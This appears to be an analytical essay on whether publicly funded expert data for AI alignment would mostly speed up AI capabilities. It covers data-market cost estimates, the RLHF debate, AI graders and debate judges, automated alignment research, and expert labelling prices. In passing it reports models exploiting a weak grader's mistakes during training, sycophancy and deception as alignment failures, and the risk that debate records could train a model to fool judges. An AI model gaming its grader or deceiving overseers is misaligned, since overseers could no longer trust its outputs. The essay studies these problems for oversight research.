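A trial would be more convincing than any survey. A funder could give a randomly chosen half of its grant holders credit restricted to buying expert data or recruiting participants for experiments. If most of the credit went unspent, or if recipients bought no more data than the other half did from their ordinary grants, lack of money was not what held them back. If they spent it on many different things, that would favour giving researchers budgets of their own. If several groups independently ordered the same kind of data, a government would have a good reason to buy it once and publish it, and would know roughly what to buy.

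## The case that the data would mainly advance AI capabilities

Any developer could train on a public dataset of expert judgments, including the physicians' answer to the ulcer case. A model that learned from ten thousand such cases would be better at medicine, whatever the government's reason for funding the data. Critics worry that money meant for alignment would mostly pay for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what people intend.

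The case for public funding is that data costs almost nothing to copy, a property that *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls nonrivalry. But this means Google could use the data as easily as a university could, and Google could probably do more with it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), a post from the task vendor Mechanize, explains that a model in training attempts each task many times, and every attempt uses computing power. The post assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task for one training run. A developer that reuses the task in five runs spends $2,400. At that rate, using 10,000 tasks this way would take $24 million of computing, and a university group with $100,000 could afford about 40 tasks.

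Mechanize wants laboratories to spend heavily on tasks, and its $24 million figure is based on a list price and a forecast that attempts will get longer. But even a tenth of that is more than most academic groups have.

The gain also depends on how much expert data a company already has. Ten thousand new tasks would add 1 percent to a stock of a million but double a stock of ten thousand. So a company with plenty of chips that has fallen behind in buying expert data, rather than the market leader, might gain the most.

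### If progress is short of data

*A Stargate for Data* (Depue, 2026) makes the argument that should trouble supporters most, although it is not about alignment. Depue thinks AI developers are starting to run short of data, not computing power. By his count, the public internet holds only about 300 trillion tokens of useful human text, which developers will soon exhaust. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers delayed the shortage, but hard problems are running out too. Much of the remaining data is in private files or people's heads. Depue believes models would already be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had as much training material for those fields.

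Collecting that knowledge from people is expensive. Depue estimates that spending on data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' internal efforts, and expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to almost double every year. He also expects extra data to become more valuable as models improve, because a dataset that lets a system do all of a job instead of 99 percent of it can justify a higher price than any earlier improvement could. He wants governments to treat data as a national strategic asset, like computing power, and worries that China could organise data collection on a national scale.

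If Depue is right, collecting data for alignment would also advance AI capabilities. The physicians' written reasons are the kind of unpublished know-how he wants collected, as are the notes and abandoned drafts from finished research projects. Alignment researchers want those notes and drafts for testing AI agents, but a developer trying to automate research would want them at least as much.

Depue's forecast could easily be too high. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* summarised older internal OpenAI projections, obtained by The Information, in which the company's annual data bill fell from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The vendors' growth since then fits Depue's account better, but it doesn't measure how much progress the money bought.

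### If progress depends mostly on other things

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks AI companies have gained fairly little from paying experts to label or write individual data points. He estimates that AI progress would slow by less than 25 percent if each company held this spending at about $100 million a year.

Greenblatt defended this view in August 2026 in a debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He estimates that companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He also distinguishes paying people to make data from research into choosing and processing it. Better filtering of web text, for instance, has improved models a great deal, and researchers can work on it with computers and no experts. He says reinforcement learning environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have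 learned which ones to build and because AI systems now do much of the building. He thinks most labellers need decent general judgment but don't need to know more than the model. He also thinks that training a model in some fields improves it in others where it has few labels.

Depue credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused data collection. But Greenblatt notes that Anthropic does not seem to be hiring mathematicians and security experts in large numbers to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. They could both be partly right, since Depue's "focused collection" includes custom tasks and dedicated research teams, and a company could have AI systems write most of those tasks. Only the laboratories' unpublished records would show how much of the data came from human experts.

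Patel objected that a small share of spending can still be essential. Oil is about 1.5 percent of GDP, he said, but the economy would stop without it. The analogy is a good argument that losing expert data would do harm, but a much weaker one about the effect of a public dataset. An economy that depends on oil may still gain almost nothing from one more tanker, and a public dataset would likewise add only a little to a large existing supply.

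Greenblatt's figure is a judgment, and he has not published a model behind it. It is also not tiny, and someone who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast could reasonably care about a 10 or 20 percent loss of pace.

### Why the cost estimates conflict

Greenblatt's ratio seems to conflict with a widely quoted estimate by Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the combined estimated revenues of labelling companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor with the combined cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. According to their footnotes, they counted only the final training run of each model.

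The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on computing to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

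These shares reverse the result. If final runs are 9.6 percent of research computing, data at 3.1 times the cost of the final runs is about 30 percent of research computing, so computing costs about 3.4 times as much as data. With MiniMax's share, computing costs only 1.4 times as much. Both figures are below Greenblatt's 10 or 20, but Zhu and Kang compared a whole industry's revenue with the costs of six models, which overstates the relative cost of data.

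More recent figures are closer to Depue's. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Even if OpenAI accounted for a third of Depue's $7 billion data market, its planned training spending would be about 14 times its spending on data.

Zhu and Kang also offer two case studies, which need the same care. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model on some 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per human label, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, so MiniMax may have paid for far fewer human labels than the estimate implies. The other case is more worrying because it suggests that a small public dataset could be enough to teach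 a model a narrow skill. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, matched GPT-4o at that task after training on 600 high-quality examples with $360 of computing.

### What $40 million would add

If a government spent $40 million on expert data in a year, slightly more than the Alignment Project's whole £27 million, that would equal about 0.6 percent of a $7 billion market. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives a higher estimate of more than $10 billion for laboratories' spending in 2025, which would put the share below 0.4 percent.

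The comparison understates the programme's effect on capabilities, because purchased data usually benefits only its buyer and public data is open to every company. According to The Verge's article, about five companies account for the vast majority of spending. If all five would otherwise have had to buy the same material, publishing it would save them $200 million in total, or nearly 3 percent of the market.

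Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough effect on speed. Five companies limited to $100 million each would spend $500 million, so the other $6.5 billion buys less than a quarter of the current pace of progress. If every dollar of it bought the same amount, $200 million would buy less than 0.8 percent of the pace, or under three days of progress a year. With diminishing returns, the effect would be smaller still, because the last dollars buy less than the average. Under Depue's assumptions, it could be much larger.

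All of this holds only if the public data resembles what laboratories already buy. Companies buy a type of data until the next batch is barely worth its price, so one more batch is worth roughly what it costs. Data they could have bought but didn't is worth less to them than it costs. But some data was never for sale, such as hospital records that only a public body can make available, or the working papers of a research group that would not have dealt with a vendor. The cost of such data is no guide to its value to a developer, so the subsidy could exceed 0.6 percent.

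Although $40 million is very small compared with the data market, it is more than three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment work, a much smaller field, in the year before the Alignment Project began.

### The argument over RLHF

Alignment researchers have had this dispute before, over RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a first step towards harder alignment techniques, including debate. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, critics argued that he had mainly helped to make AI profitable.

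Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that researchers can't work productively on the hard problems until they have built the basic solution and watched it fail. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote, he guessed "wildly" that his own work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

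Oliver Habryka, the most persistent critic in the comments, thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano attributed it to the free chat interface and years of progress that the public hadn't noticed, and thought that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. They came closer to agreeing when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano could accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

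Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable because it behaved so erratically in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though he was relying on an outsider's guess. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did. They did not resolve whether a lack of RLHF explained Bing's behavior.

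OpenAI needed few contractors for InstructGPT. Any effect RLHF had on the pace of AI came from showing that the method worked, and had little to do with the amount spent on labels. The $40 million calculation would miss this kind of effect. A public project that discovered a much better way to record expert reasoning could influence what every laboratory buys, even if nobody trained on the project's data.

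A critic commenting on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, he was to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. The critic's argument is stronger against a dataset that only duplicates what laboratories own. Even then, publishing the data would give outside researchers something new without benefiting its original owners, though rival developers would also gain from it.

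One early RLHF researcher also admitted expecting debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. This counts against optimism about timing, since the commercially useful part of the research programme arrived years before the part that was supposed to justify it.

### Which data trains capability most directly

The label "alignment data" doesn't determine what a dataset is useful for. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They scored the capabilities of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

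Scores on many of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked the models' general capability. Two question sets that researchers use in oversight experiments, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), had correlations with capability of 78 and 89 percent. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, reached 82 percent. A test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of minus 67 percent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

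Those models are now old, and the correlation shows only that more capable models score higher on GPQA, which doesn't mean that training on GPQA makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues also scored models working alone, whereas a sandwiching experiment measures how well a person does with a model's help. Still, the finding is a good reason not to trust a benchmark's label, and Ren and colleagues say that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are independent of capability.

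With that caution, the three kinds of data can be roughly ranked by how directly they train capability. Hard tasks with trusted answers come first. A developer can use each one for reinforcement learning by rewarding the model when its answer matches the experts', and can also train the model to imitate the experts' reasons. Unfortunately, these tasks are also the strongest candidates for a shared dataset.

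Expert judgments of model outputs are the next most useful data. Rubrics and written corrections are nearly as useful as trusted answers, since a developer can apply a rubric to any later model. Bare preferences between two answers are less useful, because they seem to work best for models from the same family as the ones that wrote the answers.

Records of people overseeing AI systems are the least useful of the three kinds of data for advancing general capabilities. Many of the verdicts are wrong, which is why they are collected, and a retired schoolteacher's mistaken choice of treatment plan won't make a model better at medicine. But a developer could use thousands of debates, each marked with whether the judge was fooled, to train a model to fool judges, and for that skill oversight records may be the most dangerous of the three.

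### A test before publication

A funder could check this ranking on a pilot batch by holding either the data or the training methods fixed and changing the other. Patel described an experiment of this kind that he is running with a student, Jerry Han. They train on each year's data since 2019 with today's best methods, and on today's data with each year's methods. Greenblatt suggested comparing current training methods that use very few human experts with 2024 methods that use a great many, and he expects the current methods to do well. That comparison changes the methods and the amount of expert data together, so it can't separate their effects.

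Suppose the pilot has 1,000 medical cases. Researchers could train three copies of an openly available model with the same amount of computing: one on the pilot cases, one on commercial tasks that cost the same, and one on AI-written cases based on published textbooks. They would then test all three on medicine, general ability and sycophancy. The copy trained on AI-written cases shows how much a developer could gain without paying experts. If the commercial tasks raise general ability by 4 points more than the AI-written cases, and the pilot cases raise it by 1 point more, then a dollar of public data helps capabilities about a quarter as much as a dollar of a laboratory's own spending. A ratio near one would mean that the critics are right about that kind of data.

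The researchers should repeat the comparison with more computing power, to see whether the richest developers gain the most. They should also repeat it with a model that has already been trained on a lot of expert data. They should test oversight records separately, by training a copy of the model on them and counting how often it misleads new judges. At Mechanize's assumed prices, one run on 1,000 tasks would cost $480,000, so they would need a smaller and cheaper model, and its results might not carry over to the best models. The test also would not detect a new method spreading the way RLHF did.

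The funder could also measure the data's value by asking laboratories to bid on a batch like the pilot that it does not intend to publish. Bids close to the cost of collection would mean that the laboratories see it as ordinary training data. The funder would have to do all this before it published anything, because nobody can recall a dataset once developers have copied it. If the results were bad, it could still restrict access or spend the rest of the money on live oversight experiments.

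## The case that AI systems will take over the labelling

Testing a pilot batch takes time, and on one view a public dataset has little to spare. The Alignment Project made its first grants seven months after its launch. A government that announced a dataset today would have to recruit physicians, write instructions, run the pilot and check the results, so it might not publish until 2028. If AI models can write the cases, grade the answers and explain the mistakes by then, the government will have paid for work that no longer needs people.

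AI systems have already begun to take over the labelling. Greenblatt says they do much of the work of building training environments, and OpenAI has dismissed contractors who had AI do their labelling.

### How a model's verdict replaces a person's

With AI feedback, a language model chooses between plan A and plan B instead of the physician. The developer gives the model the case, both plans and a written principle, such as "prefer the plan with the least risk of serious harm to this patient", and asks which plan fits the principle better. The developer then trains the reward model on that answer, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early version of this method. In Ye and Benton's summary, people write a list of principles, and language models use it to generate both sample answers and preference data.

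Unlike a general principle, an expert's rubric can supply medical knowledge that the model lacks. The earlier rubric for the ulcer case gives five points for checking the kidneys and minus eight for restarting the drug too early. If it also gave three points for treating the ulcer, a plan that checked the kidneys and treated the ulcer but restarted the drug too early would score 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 out of 8. A model can check a new plan against each item, and the developer can use the score directly as the reward. The physician writes the rubric once, and the model can apply it to any number of plans.

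*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used physicians' rubrics from HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, sending GPT-4.1 a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models gave exams the same scores as the most expensive models when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, so the cheap grading depended on somebody having already worked out the right answers.

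Models can write rubrics too, with mixed results. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), machine-written rubrics for financial research contained 41 to 81 percent of the experts' criteria with the expected values, depending on the benchmark. People who revised model-written safety rubrics in *RUBAS* (2026) mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a way to avoid new labels. One model learns to write rubrics that separate expert human writing from AI writing, and a second model is trained to score well on them. The rubrics may still be biased towards the model that helped produce them.

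### How closely model graders agree with experts

Experts disagree, so a fair test compares an AI grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. Both figures are available for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's set of professional tasks; *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench that also tested graders on English cases; *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026); and *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and the balanced version gives equal weight to criteria an answer met and criteria it missed.

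| Study | What the grader judged | Measure | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | Same choice | 66% | 71% |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | Balanced F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Answers to business cases | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
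| *MKA* | Whether work passes a factual check | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The graders come close to the experts in every row, but that is an undemanding standard where the experts often disagree with each other. The experts agree almost perfectly in *MKA* because its rubrics contain objective checks, such as computed values and required fields.

The evidence conflicts on judgments of research, which alignment researchers care most about. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared AI-written research reports and agreed with individual specialists 68 percent of the time, more often than the specialists agreed with each other. The test covered only ten pairs of reports. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a model judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty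 Assessment* (2026) preferred research questions from real papers, while the model judges preferred ones written by GPT-5.5. Training a model on labels with this bias would make it write more like an AI model.

High correlations can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a model's scores on executive decisions correlated better with human scores than human scores did with each other, because the model overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, which widened the spread of its scores. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges generally agreed with clinical specialists on the best system but ranked the others differently. The average correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below zero for a panel of models. Identifying the best system may be enough for a hospital choosing a product, but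 training also depends on ranking the mediocre answers correctly.

### Making expert feedback go further

Ye and Benton, who trained a grading model on written critiques, also measured how few expert judgments the method needs. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans for alignment experiments, and in another, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert in both. When it scored every output, training took on the order of 100,000 judgments, and the resulting improvement was the target.

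Training against a weak grader with no expert help achieved 39 percent of that improvement for plans and 8 percent for stories, before the models began to exploit the grader's mistakes. Ye and Benton then had the expert periodically critique new outputs and retrained the grader on the critiques. Haiku achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the expert judgments, and Qwen achieved about 80 percent of it with as little as a twentieth.

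These results count against a large fixed corpus. The grader's agreement with the expert fell during training, so the expert had to keep judging the current model's outputs. Critiques of a 2026 model would be of limited use for training a 2028 model. The expert's written reasons still mattered, because a grader trained only on the expert's scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update.

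Even with these savings, a lot of work remains. A tenth of 100,000 judgments is about 10,000. If each took an hour, as comparisons in *GDPval* did, one person would need roughly five years to make the judgments for a single skill.

### Debate with an AI judge

AI models can also replace the non-specialist judge, the retired schoolteacher in the earlier example. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution and defended it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then responded, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

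| Strong model | Weaker judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

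The gains are in F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections independently. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 percent when a critic took part. Where debate worked, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, the error that trains bad behavior into a model. One critique worked as well as a full exchange, so the method needs fairly little computation.

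With only five pairings tested, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks without checkable answers or train any model on the judges' verdicts. A developer also has to find out whether its own pairing works, which for treatment plans would require a set of cases whose answers physicians had already settled.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has gone further and automated alignment research itself. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's scores on three to five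 benchmarks. A method counted only if the model did not get clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to propose methods. The researchers' proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 percent on average. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at 20 percent.

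Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and researchers' scores as directly comparable. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the best attempt favours lucky scores. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher.

In another experiment in the report, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, its best solution scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons. If the result holds up, developers can fix known, measurable failures with very few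 human labels. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody has tested whether the gains last after further reinforcement learning.

The agents relied on tests that people had chosen. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before admitting it. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test items. An agent that practised on a single benchmark did not find a method that generalised. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. They say that their findings may not carry over to hard-to-supervise research, and that agents can't work on a failure nobody knows how to measure.

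### Errors that graders share

Developers could ask several models to check one another, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

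n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time.

More capable AI judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On comparisons from a safety dataset, the same three averaged 71 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for much smaller open models, though errors in the dataset's labels may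 partly explain the low scores. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

If every grader makes the same error, they won't disagree about it, so comparing graders with each other won't reveal it, but comparing them with physicians will unless the physicians make the same error.

### What would be left for experts

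If model graders do take over, experts will be needed mainly to check the graders. Suppose a grader passes a share p of 10,000 treatment plans. It passes a fraction s of the good plans and a fraction f of the bad ones. If θ is the true share of good plans, then p = sθ + f(1 − θ), which gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human labels to correct for an AI grader's errors. If a grader passes 90 percent of good plans, 30 percent of bad ones and 66 percent of all plans, then 60 percent of the plans are actually good. Physicians could estimate the first two rates by identifying 100 good plans and 100 bad ones for the grader to judge.

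With only those 200 labels, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. If the physicians had ignored the grader and judged 200 randomly chosen plans, the margin would have been about 7 points, so using this grader makes the estimate less precise. A grader with s at 0.95 and f at 0.05 would cut the margin to about 3.6 points, which would otherwise take about 700 expert labels.

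AI grading saves fewer labels for the most advanced models. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can more than halve the number of true labels needed if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades.

These labels have to be more accurate than ordinary training data, because any error in them carries over to every grader that developers check against them. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded 911 items, and their agreement was only 0.756 in balanced F1. The reconciled labels agreed with one physician at 0.858 and with the other at 0.898, so either physician alone would have set a noticeably worse standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a useful rule for the next step, which is to adjust the grader to fit the experts' labels and never the reverse.

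Researchers were still using HealthBench's 60,896 physician grades to check graders in late 2026. Because those grades are already public, a government would do better to start with fields no company has covered, such as plans for alignment research. Its dataset should include cases where graders are known to fail, including human work set beside fluent machine writing, and mediocre answers that differ only slightly. The government would also have to add outputs from new models regularly.

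Laboratories with access to the best AI graders have not stopped paying experts. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that growth in Mercor's expert hours was accelerating even with models helping to build the tasks, though Mercor sells those hours. A public programme could be much smaller. Instead of paying for one physician's grade on each of 10,000 cases, it might pay three physicians to grade each of 1,000 cases separately and then settle their differences. That would take 3,000 gradings instead of 10,000, plus the time to settle disagreements, but it would need physicians whose judgment others would accept as the standard.

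## What an expert judgment costs

Having three physicians separately grade 1,000 cases could cost less than $3,000 or as much as $6 million. Published prices for one item of expert work run from under a dollar to about $2,000, and a few tasks cost $20,000. Most of the difference comes from how much work each item takes. A lawyer can check a short answer in two minutes, but writing and checking a larger item takes hours.

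### Published prices

Academic researchers often state what they paid. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI models ask people for the facts missing from a legal question. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assembles questions on Korean law. *ORCA* (2026) tests how well models translate data science code, and *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels distorted thinking in counselling conversations. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited lawyers to compare and score legal documents written by an AI model.

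Commercial prices are harder to find. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates what that vendor's experts earn, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate for cancer specialists. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments.

| Source | Who did the work | Hourly rate | Time or cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Undergraduates in China | $7 | $0.70 per drafted legal query |
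| Zhang and colleagues | Law graduates with master's degrees in China | $15 | About 3 minutes to check the data from one court case |
| *ORCA* | Data scientists | $24 | 35 minutes for a short item, 2.5 hours for a project |
| Lee and colleagues | Law graduates and students in South Korea | About $30 | $0.94 per item revised or rated |
| Zhong and colleagues | Psychology experts in China | $45, or about $5 | No figure given |
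| Sacra | Mercor's experts | Above $85 on average | No figure given |
| Yang and colleagues | Practising lawyers, mostly recruited through a data company | $125 or $1,000 (assigned values) | About $16 per judgment |
| *Metric Match* | Oncologists | Up to $500 | Sometimes several hours |
| Barber and Denain | Builders of training tasks | No figure given | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |

Zhong and colleagues give two accounts of local pay that cannot both be right. They report paying $45 an hour, well above the $25 to $30 they say local research assistants earn. Later in the same paper, they report paying evaluators 35 yuan, about $5, and call that roughly double the local rate.

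Yang and colleagues received some of their lawyers' time free through law firms' pro bono programmes. They valued that time at $1,000 an hour and the time of lawyers from Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125 an hour. The total came to $48,500 for 3,069 judgments. At those rates, the law firms would have supplied about 21 of the 242 hours but more than 40 percent of the value.

Other published values are also not payments. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of AI agents that gather and organise information, estimates that one person's attempt at its 110 tasks would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, or $45 a task. OpenAI valued each task in *GDPval* by multiplying the time an expert would need by the median wage in that occupation. This estimates what an employer would pay for the work, not what OpenAI paid the experts who wrote and reviewed the task.

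### Why prices differ so much

Suppose a vendor pays an expert $100 an hour for a task that takes 2.5 hours, and this pay is 65 percent of what the vendor charges. The task costs the buyer $385, about 410 times the $0.94 that Lee and colleagues paid for one item. The longer time accounts for a factor of 80, the higher pay for 3.3, and the vendor's share for 1.5.

How long an expert takes depends mostly on whether they are writing something or judging something that already exists. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a rubric. They compared the same three documents in pairs, so the reading was spread over three judgments. Their choices matched the quality differences the researchers had built into the documents better than their rubric scores did, although about two-thirds of their preference for the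 better documents was linked to length. Judging can take much longer, as in *GDPval*, where each comparison took about an hour.

Hourly pay depends on how scarce the skill is and what else the expert could earn. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite estimates of $1 to $50 an hour across all kinds of data annotation. Lawyers with master's degrees cost $15 an hour in China, while American rates are many times higher. A government can save money by recruiting abroad for subjects such as mathematics, but not for questions about its own country's law.

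Review adds more time. In *ORCA*, checking took 15 of the 35 minutes spent on a short item and 1 of the 2.5 hours spent on a project. *GDPval* tasks went through an average of five human reviews, and none had fewer than three.

Review also raises the cost of each accepted item, because somebody has to pay for the rejected ones too. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote very hard academic questions, and the organisers discarded any that leading AI models could already answer. The remaining questions then had to pass two rounds of human review. An expert could therefore write a sound question that never entered the dataset.

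Rejecting a question is much cheaper before an expert reads it. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write 3,035 draft questions and then filter them. Only 816 passed, so the lawyers never had to read the other 2,219. The final dataset has 226 questions. This works for drafting legal questions from statutes, where the correct answer follows from the text. It is riskier for hard-to-verify tasks, because the model may discard the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones researchers most need.

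The vendor's share is the smallest of the three factors. According to Sacra, Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay, so a buyer pays between $143 and $167 for each hour that earns the expert $100.

### An illustrative budget

These figures are enough for a rough budget for 100,000 hard tasks with trusted answers. Suppose each takes 2.5 hours of expert time, as *ORCA*'s projects did including the checking. At $100 an hour, slightly more than Mercor's average, that comes to $250. If the vendor passes on 65 percent, the buyer pays $385. If 40 percent of the items then fail review and the buyer has to pay for them anyway, the cost of each accepted item is

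(2.5 × $100) / (0.65 × 0.60) ≈ $641.

At $641 per accepted item, 100,000 items cost about $64 million. Of each $641, the experts receive $250 for the accepted item and about $167 for work on rejected ones, and the vendor keeps about $224.

The 40 percent failure rate is a guess, though a plausible one. Zhong and colleagues had experts label 4,231 conversations and dropped the 41 percent on which the experts could not agree, leaving 2,499. A vendor that charges only for accepted items would include the failures in its price, so the $641 should be compared with Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 a task, and it falls well inside it.

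Each row of the next table changes only one part of the budget, except the second, which also removes the vendor.

| Assumption | Cost per accepted item | Cost of 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | $641 | $64 million |
| Experts earn $24 an hour and the buyer recruits them directly | $100 | $10 million |
| Each item takes half an hour | $128 | $13 million |
| Only 10 percent of items fail review | $427 | $43 million |
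| Experts repair each failed item in one extra hour | $446 | $45 million |
| Experts earn $500 an hour | $3,205 | $321 million |

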